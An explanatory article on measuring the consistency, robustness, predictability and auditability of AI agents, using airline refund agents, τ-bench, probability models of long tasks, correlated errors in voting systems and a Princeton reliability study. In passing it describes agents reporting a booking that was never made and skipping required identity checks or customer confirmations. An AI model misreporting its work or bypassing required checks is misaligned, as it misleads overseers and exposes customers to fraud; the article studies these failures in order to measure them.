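# Consistency, Predictability and Auditability in Autonomous AI Systems

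## What consistency, predictability and auditability mean

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. Usually a language model, a program trained to produce text, chooses the actions and carries them out by calling software tools such as databases, web browsers and payment systems. Companies use agents to modify code, manage databases and deal with customers, often with nobody checking each step. Besides whether an agent can do a job, they therefore need to know whether it will do the same thing when given the same job again (consistency), whether anyone can foresee when it will fail (predictability), and whether someone can check afterwards what it did (auditability). Engineers who build aircraft controls and reactor protection systems have worked on such questions for decades, mostly under the name "dependability".

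### Two refund agents with the same score

An agent that handles refunds for an airline might read a customer's message, look up the booking, check the airline's written policy, and then pay or decline the refund. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind of agent. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent works on a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent succeeds if the database ends in the one state that the policy and the customer's wishes permit, and its replies contain the information the customer needed.

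Suppose the airline tries two agents that each settle 90% of requests correctly. Agent A always fails on requests about partly used tickets, which make up 10% of the total, and gets every other request right. Agent B has a 10% chance of getting any request wrong. The airline can send requests about partly used tickets to its staff and leave the rest to Agent A. No such rule works for Agent B, because it would still get about 10% of the remaining requests wrong whichever ones the staff took over.

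*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) draws the same contrast and adds a refund agent that does worse than Agent B. Given the same request five times, it approves the refund three times and denies it twice. Two customers in the same position then get different answers, which could damage the airline's reputation and perhaps lead to a lawsuit.

Agent A's advantage depends on somebody noticing the pattern. Until then, every customer with a partly used ticket gets the wrong answer and would have done better with Agent B, where asking again usually gets the right one.

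### The terms, applied to the refund agent

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. The trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's actions in that run. For example, an airline's agent might open a booking, read the fare rules and issue a refund. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory, limits and instructions. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and model together. If the airline adds a rule to the harness that blocks refunds above $500, it has a different agent with the same model. The guide also distinguishes an agent's closing message from the outcome, because an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

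Capability is what a system can do, usually measured as its average success rate on a set of tasks. Both refund agents score 90% by this measure. Reliability is how dependably a system performs its function under stated conditions. Two measures of repeated success help show how it differs from capability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for work such as customer service, is the chance that all k runs succeed. Over five runs, Agent A scores 90% on both measures, while Agent B scores nearly 100% on pass@5 and about 59% on pass^5. Which agent looks better depends on whether one success is enough. It often is for a programmer who can test five candidate solutions and keep the one that works, but not for an airline customer, who gets only one answer.

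Consistency is how far repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome, actions and resource use. An agent can be consistent in one of these without the others. Suppose the refund agent always reaches the right verdict but sometimes verifies the customer's identity before opening the account and sometimes after. Its trajectories vary even though its outcomes are consistent, so whoever reviews its work has a different procedure to check from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues also imagine a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure usage) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. They concede that consistency is not always wanted. A brainstorming tool, for example, should not produce the same ideas every time.

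Robustness is how well an agent maintains its performance when the wording, tools or surroundings change but the task does not. For example, one customer may ask to "cancel my booking and refund me" while another writes "I can't fly Friday, can I have my money back?" The flight database may start returning dates in a new format, or a lookup may time out, forcing the agent to retry. Testers measure robustness by changing details like these that should not affect the outcome, rather than repeating the task under identical conditions as they would to measure consistency. The two are hard to distinguish in deployment because customers word their requests differently. If similar requests end differently, an airline will not know at first whether chance or phrasing was responsible.

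Predictability is how well the system, or people, can predict when it will succeed or fail. Staff who know about partly used tickets can predict Agent A's failures even if the agent gives no warning. If an agent gives confidence scores, their calibration and discrimination matter. Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual success rate. If they are well calibrated, 80% of the refunds marked 80% confident are right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate the runs that succeed from those that fail. Either refund agent could put 90% on every request and be perfectly calibrated, but the scores would be useless for deciding which requests to send to a person. An agent with poor calibration and good discrimination is more useful here, because the airline can still send the lowest-ranked requests to staff.

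Auditability is how well someone else can reconstruct and check what a system did, under what authority, and which version of it was running. If a customer disputes a refund six months later, the reviewer needs the trajectory, the policy as it then stood, a record of who allowed the agent to pay out, and the versions of the model and harness. Undisputed cases are also worth checking, because an agent can reach a good outcome through a bad procedure. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could pass their test even if it processed a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skipped the identity check because the caller had volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the real account holder, so no harm followed, but an impostor who guessed a reference would also have got through.

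Success rates do not measure any of this. The UK government's AI Security Institute therefore reads transcripts of its test runs to find patterns of behaviour and ways of failing. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) scores agents on the τ-bench airline and retail tasks, with separate checks on what they did and what they told the customer about the policy.

### Where the ideas come from

Most of these terms are related to older ones. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) presents definitions that a joint committee of computer engineers began to work on in 1980. Its original definition of dependability is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be ...", which emphasizes the need for grounds for that trust. Its alternative definition provides a test, under which a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are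 more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Reliability, defined as continuity of correct service, is one attribute of dependability, alongside availability, safety, integrity (the absence of improper alterations) and maintainability.

The taxonomy also divides a breakdown into three steps. A fault is the cause, an error is the part of the system's state that the fault has corrupted, and a failure happens when the error reaches the service users receive. In the refund agent, the fault might be an outdated fare rule in the policy file, which lies dormant until a customer with that fare writes in. The agent then marks the ticket as refundable (the error) and pays out (the failure). A check before the payout could still prevent the failure.

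Avižienis and colleagues describe counterparts to several of the properties above. They treat robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, and accountability as having a trustworthy record of who performed an operation, which is close to the "with what authority" part of auditability. They distinguish signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. They call a fault solid if engineers can reproduce the conditions that trigger it and elusive if they cannot. By analogy, Agent A has a solid fault and Agent B an elusive one. Their term "consistent failure" means that all users see the same incorrect service, not that repeated runs give the same result.

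Regulators turned ideas like these into demands on software. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells aircraft makers to assume that any single component will fail, however unlikely that is, and to design so that no single failure is catastrophic. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular on system safety, requires failures to be less likely the more severe their effects, and Rabanser and colleagues give the usual target for catastrophic failures as below one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA wants such numbers to supplement engineering judgment, not replace it. For airborne software, the FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes guidance made up of objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they were satisfied.

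The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, wants more than test results for digital equipment. Analogue equipment behaves continuously, so good results at two nearby settings support a confident inference about the settings in between. In digital equipment, a small coding mistake can cause erratic behaviour at one input but not at nearby ones. According to the NRC's *Review Process for Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2016), passing tests on a sample of inputs therefore cannot show that the equipment works across the whole range, and confidence has to come largely from a disciplined development process, whose records the reviewers audit. The NRC's draft *Guidance on Digital Computer Real-Time Performance* (2015) lists non-deterministic computation among the risky practices that designers should avoid.

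Language models fit this scheme badly. Developers train them rather than specify their behaviour requirement by requirement, so the kind of record an NRC reviewer would ask for can exist for the harness but hardly at all for the model.

### What a claim of reliability has to include

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim such as "this agent is 99% reliable" needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

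Failure is hard to define. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in a successor to τ-bench by finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. Whether that was a failure depends on whose interests the agent was there to serve. Avižienis and colleagues would judge it against the system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than the written specification, which may itself be wrong, and they accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover unacceptable procedures as well as wrong results, and they would count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person. If Agent A learned to refer every partly used ticket to staff, it would score 90% under a rule that counts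 only finished refunds and 100% under Pan and colleagues' definition.

The operating envelope is the stated range of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim is meant to hold. A success rate measured on single travellers with domestic tickets is weak evidence about group bookings with three connecting airlines. Researchers disagree about how far such a boundary can be drawn for agents. Reliability is classically defined as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues think agents do not yet meet the assumptions behind that definition. An agent may come across web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed, so there is no fixed pattern of demand over which to calculate a failure rate. They propose measuring behaviour now, with twelve metrics, while the formal theory is still being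 developed. Pan and colleagues are more willing to apply the established methods, counting exposure in miles, task-hours or tool calls depending on the system. The disagreement seems mostly to be about what to do first, and it matters less for a refund agent with a dozen tools than for a general assistant with a web browser.

Evidence means tests before release, then monitoring and the study of incidents afterwards. It goes out of date when the airline rewrites its refund policy, edits the agent's instructions or moves to a newer model, because the old results came from an earlier version of the system. Pan and colleagues recommend that the airline document each change and retest whatever it affects.

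### Determinism, consistency and correctness

A system is deterministic if identical input always produces identical output. (The NRC uses the word differently, to mean that the delay between stimulus and response has a guaranteed maximum and minimum.) Making an agent like Agent B deterministic would not guarantee correct decisions, or the same decision on nearly identical requests. A program that answers "declined" to every refund request is deterministic, consistent and easy to audit, but it wrongly refuses every customer who is owed money. A more elaborate deterministic agent might approve a request and then refuse the same request with a comma added, because the input is no longer identical.

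An agent can be consistent without being deterministic. It can word its replies differently and look things up in a different order on each run, yet still pay the right refund every time. τ-bench relies on this, since it lets the conversation vary and compares the final state of the database with the expected state.

Consistency also does not make an answer correct. Rabanser and colleagues describe a man who asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could claim the discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. If the chatbot had given every bereaved customer the same answer, it would have been more consistent, but the answer would still have been wrong and would have cost the airline more.

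Auditability is separate from consistency and predictability. After an agent has paid a mistaken refund, a complete record lets the airline find the mistake, reverse it and perhaps fix the cause. An agent could also be right every time but leave no record, in which case the airline couldn't show an outsider that it had been right.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never failed would give consistent outcomes and could be perfectly calibrated by stating complete confidence in every answer. It would not necessarily be auditable, because even a successful agent leaves no record of its work unless someone builds a way to keep one. Agents in use do fail, at varying rates. As their average success rate rises, do consistency, robustness and predictability also improve, or do developers have to engineer and test for each of them separately?

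## What probability theory says about repeated and long tasks

We have to assume something about how an agent's failures are related before we can use its average success rate to predict how often it will succeed eight times in a row or finish a hundred-step job.

### Repeating a task

The airline's Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every request. Suppose its runs are independent, meaning the outcome of one run does not change the chances of the next. Then two runs both succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and eight runs all succeed with probability 0.9^8, or about 0.43. Agent A's pass^8 is 0.90 because it fails on the same requests every time.

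Most agents fall somewhere between the two. If the chance of success p varies from task to task, pass^8 is the average of p^8, which is never lower than the eighth power of the average p. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses the gap between these two numbers as a test. A large gap means the runs share something, such as the difficulty of the task or a common prompt, and should not be treated as independent samples.

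Data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI agents against the time skilled people need for the same tasks, fail this kind of test. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous (all successes or all failures), against about 60% predicted under independence. Many of these agents' failures therefore recur on the same tasks, as Agent A's do, so testers may be able to find them.

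To measure pass^k, testers must run each task several times. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four runs and the tester wants pass^2. Squaring the observed rate gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, which is too high on average because it includes pairs that match a run with itself. Yao and colleagues count only sets of different runs. Their estimate from c successes in n runs is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Four runs form six pairs, and three of them contain no failure, so the estimate is 3/6, or 0.50. The tester then averages the estimates for all tasks.

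The estimator has no systematic error if the runs of each task are independent and equally likely to succeed. It needs at least k runs per task. With exactly k runs, each task can score only 0 or 1, so the result is noisy unless there are many tasks.

### Longer tasks

The same multiplication applies to the steps within a run. If an agent must get all 100 steps of a task right, and has an independent 99% chance of success at each, it finishes the task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. To finish 90% of the time, it needs a success rate per step of 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9%, which means cutting the failure rate per step from 1% to about 0.1%.

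In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied this reasoning to minutes instead of steps. He used the hazard rate, a term from survival analysis for the chance that something that has not failed yet will fail in the next moment. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute that a person would need for the task. Under this model, the agent's success rate decays exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life is its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

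If the half-life is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). The agent therefore succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). That length is about 0.32 of the half-life for p = 80%, 0.15 for 90%, and 0.0145 for 99%. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete 39-minute tasks with 80% reliability, but would reach 99% only on tasks of 1 minute 44 seconds. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten.

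On this model, reliability improves as capability grows, but with a delay. METR found that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months. Ord calculated that if this continued, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

Ord's constant-hazard model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve. However, it implies that 80% horizons are about three times shorter than 50% horizons, while *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts them at four to six times shorter.

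### Recovery and self-reinforcing mistakes

Multiplying the success rates of each step assumes that any mistake ruins the task. Suppose instead that an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then ruin the task, so the agent finishes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. In this example, catching and repairing mistakes, whether the model or the harness does it, raises the completion rate as much as cutting the model's error rate tenfold.

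Ord took the good fit of his constant-hazard model as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. In METR's data, people completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, they would have completed under 1% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord noted that better recovery might explain the slower decline, but so might the pooling of people with different abilities.

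A model can also become more likely to make errors after seeing its own earlier errors in the conversation, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls "self-conditioning". The experiments used the simple task of looking up values in a dictionary and keeping a running sum. Telling the models to verify their work did not fully fix the problem. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but that works only if the task does not depend on anything older. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises the results, self-conditioning did not depend on the model's size but disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering.

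Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1% per step until the first one and 5% per step afterwards. The expected number of mistakes in 100 steps is then about 2.5, compared with 1 if the chance stayed at 1%. The extra mistakes make no difference if one mistake is fatal, but they matter in tasks where the agent could have recovered from a single mistake.

Length alone can make a task's early steps harder. Zhao gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the same chain continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between chains of 48 and 96 steps. These were synthetic exercises without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over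 to agents. Still, they show that a success rate per step measured on short tasks can be too high for long ones.

### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

Ord no longer assumes a constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an additional "shape" parameter, which is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if the hazard falls during the task. Hamilton's estimates of this parameter cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and his estimate for people is about 0.37.

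The change shortens the horizons for high reliability. With a shape of 0.6, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, so the agent with a two-hour half-life would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about six seconds or less. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

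It is also doubtful that the hazard falls within a task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and half have one of four hours, with a constant hazard in each task. The agent then completes 45% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks shared the same constant hazard, it would complete 0.45 × 0.45, or 20%, of two-hour tasks. Instead it completes 36%, because nearly all its successes at that length come from tasks with the four-hour half-life. The hazard seems to fall although it is constant in every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves that the hazard could even be rising within each task when the overall results follow a Weibull curve or one of METR's type.

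Zhao also used METR's repeated runs, which contain more information than the curve, and found no evidence of a falling hazard. The results suggested a rising hazard for some of the most capable models, but only if the first steps of a long task are assumed to be as hard as the same steps in a short task. His arithmetic experiment contradicts that assumption. An airline that needs 99% reliability on half-hour jobs has to test such jobs directly, because it cannot calculate their reliability from a 50% horizon.

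### How much testing can prove

If an agent's true failure rate is f, the probability that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f that makes this probability 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, below 0.1%. A single failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

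The approximation is rough for very small tests, where the exact formula is better. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of 55%, because 0.55^5 is 0.05.

The rule assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of those the agent will meet, that the agent does not change, and that the tester recognises every failure. Running one refund request 300 times without a failure limits the likely failure rate for that request only. Agent A could pass all 300 runs, but it would almost certainly fail at least once in the first 50 or so requests drawn at random from the airline's inbox.

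The testing required becomes impractical at aviation's standards. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

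Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that 23 bugs had to be removed and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. They allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. A refund agent is closer to this exception than a flight controller, because it handles separate requests and an airline can test many at once. But each run costs money, and somebody has to know the right answer to check the result.

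Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by working out how much confidence a long record without failures justifies. Suppose an observer first regards all failure rates as equally likely and then sees t hours of faultless operation. The probability density for the failure rate r is now t × e^(−rt), and the chance of another t hours without failure at that rate is e^(−rt). Averaging this chance over the density gives exactly one half. A thousand faultless hours therefore justify only even odds on the next thousand, unless the observer has other grounds for confidence, such as knowledge of the design. Littlewood later repeated, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest".

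Later work has qualified the 1993 argument without overturning it. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warned that where they can measure it, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Estimates of how many miles a self-driving car must cover to demonstrate its safety use the same arithmetic as the 1993 argument.

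An airline can run its agent 300 times to check a claim of 99% success. But testing alone cannot realistically establish that the agent will wipe the bookings database less than once in a million runs, because that would take three million runs without a wipe, and the airline might have to start again after any change to the agent.

### Redundancy and shared errors

Engineers who cannot make one component reliable enough often use several. Suppose three agents handle each refund request and the majority decides. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.729 and exactly two with probability 0.243, so the majority is right 97% of the time. If the three always give the same answer, the majority is right 90% of the time, no more often than a single agent that costs the airline a third as much.

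Three copies of Agent B would therefore reach 97%, while three copies of Agent A would stay at 90%. Voting lowers accuracy on requests that an agent usually gets wrong. Three independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of being right, produce a correct majority only 35% of the time. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves that, as the number of votes grows, the failure rate approaches the share of tasks on which each vote is more likely wrong than right, plus half the share on which right and wrong are equally likely.

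In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the programs vote on the result. This once seemed to offer a way around the limits of testing. If the programs failed independently, engineers could measure the modest reliability of each one and calculate the much higher reliability of the set. Butler and Finelli calculated that if three programs each fail once in a million executions and fail independently, a majority of them fails about three times in a trillion.

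*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all of them ran on the same million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases.

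At least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were errors in geometry. For instance, when checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot 180 degrees. Without copying from one another, the students had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

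Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and said only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. Some proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent correlated failures. Butler and Finelli pointed out that such experiments can refute independence but can never establish it for highly reliable systems. Two programs that fail together once in ten million hours, on average, will probably not do so during a century of testing.

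*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Agents built from five harnesses and 23 models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

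Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs, the worst of which failed 10,469 times. No group of three failed more than 419 times, but the third program gave little protection when the other two shared the common mistake.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30%.

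Such overlap can be expressed as an effective number of votes. N votes with a pairwise correlation of r are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated samples from one model. Even at 0.53, ten votes are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent votes, and the effective number stays below two however many votes are added.

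Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, which makes a majority vote less useful. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compares share-trading calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the models had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. It was right 59.9% of the time, because a correlation of 0.96 between the models made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

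*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) reports a more encouraging case, in which a vote that combined different models corrected 36 of 37 individual failures to report the hazard codes of chemical substances. But the failures came from only a few of seven substances, so it could easily be luck that the models' errors rarely overlapped.

In the largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be partly because accurate models mainly miss questions with a tempting wrong answer. A developer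 who replaces three models with three better ones can expect each vote to be right more often, but cannot assume that the remaining errors will cancel out.

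## The Princeton study of agent reliability

Agents A and B are fictional, and their failures follow neat rules. Rabanser and colleagues, a team of six at Princeton University, measured how real agents behave. In February 2026 they released results for agents built on 14 models. Their June revision, for the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models and corrects one formula. Both times, the team concluded that accuracy had risen quickly but reliability had improved only a little.

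### The tasks and the tests

The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each model worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files or run code to find a short factual answer. People typically get more than 90% of them right. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

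Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero. Some variation remains even then because of how servers process requests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users change this setting, so they ran on the provider's defaults.

The team also ran the tests under changed conditions. It used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to rewrite each task in five ways that imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One version of a question about the population of Paris ends "latest census pls". To test tolerance of technical faults, the team gave each tool call a 20% chance of a timeout, server error or similar problem. To test tolerance of changes in the environment, it renamed data fields and altered formats,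 for example changing a departure time from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM.

After each run, the agent reviewed its own transcript and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. More sophisticated methods of estimating confidence need access to a model's internals, labelled training data or a second model, and the team wanted a method that any paying customer could use. GPT-4o read the transcripts and flagged rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

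### Twelve metrics

The team sorts its metrics into four dimensions. All of them run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − mean Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − mean of (edit distance between two runs ÷ length of the longer run) |
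| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation ÷ the mean, averaged over cost, time and other resources |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with altered formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded tasks ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − mean gap between confidence and success rate, over groups of runs with similar confidence |
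| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − mean of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − mean weight of the worst violation, over tasks that have one |

Suppose a refund agent handles two requests five times each. It gets the first right every time and the second right four times. The first request has p = 1 and scores 1. The second has p = 0.8 and scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, so the agent's outcome consistency is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. With three successes instead of four, the second request would have scored 0.04. A request that the agent gets wrong all five times also scores 1, because the metric measures agreement between runs, not success. Agent A would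 therefore score 1, and Agent B about 0.71 on average.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when two runs use each type of action in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no type in common. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose an agent verifies the customer, opens the booking, reads the policy and pays in one run, but opens the booking before verifying the customer in another. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1 for consistency. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in four steps, so the order scores 0.5.

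An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests has a prompt robustness of 0.75. Because the ratio compares only average accuracy, an agent that failed on different requests after the rewording, but on no more requests than before, would still score 1.

To measure calibration, the team sorts runs into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of runs in the bin. If Agent A or B states 90% confidence on every request, its calibration is 1 and its discrimination is 0.5, the score for random guessing. Its Brier score, which reflects both properties, is 1 − (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.91.

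The overall reliability score is the simple average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Consistency is the average of the scores for outcomes, trajectories and resources, robustness is the average of its three ratios, and predictability is the Brier score alone.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because averaging would hide rare disasters. They calculate the safety score as 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. An agent that wiped the bookings database in one run out of a hundred and committed no violations in the others would score 0.99. The team therefore reports safety separately and treats it as a hard constraint, so better consistency cannot offset a decline in safety.

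### Accuracy rose much faster than consistency

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* dashboard averages the results from both benchmarks. Claude 3 Haiku completes 16.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, completes 71.1%, but both have a consistency score of 0.72. GPT-5.5 has a higher overall reliability score (0.84, compared with 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku), mainly because its confidence ratings are far more accurate.

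These are the GAIA scores of six models in order of release, from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google:

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Mix of actions | Order of actions | Faults | Prompt | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
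| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.5 is almost twice as accurate as GPT-5.2 on GAIA, but its outcome consistency is nearly the same, at 0.60. With five runs per question, a four-to-one split lowers a question's score by 0.64 and a three-to-two split lowers it by 0.96. GPT-5.5's runs must therefore have disagreed on between 42% and 63% of the questions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the range is 17% to 25%.

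Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a problem. Claude 3 Haiku is a poor example of a consistent small model, because its consistency comes mostly from repeated failure. At its accuracy of 12.9%, outcome consistency cannot be below 0.55, however the successes are distributed, while the minimum at GPT-5.5's accuracy is 0.07. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the team classes as an efficient model, is a better example because it matches Claude 3 Haiku's consistency while getting most questions right.

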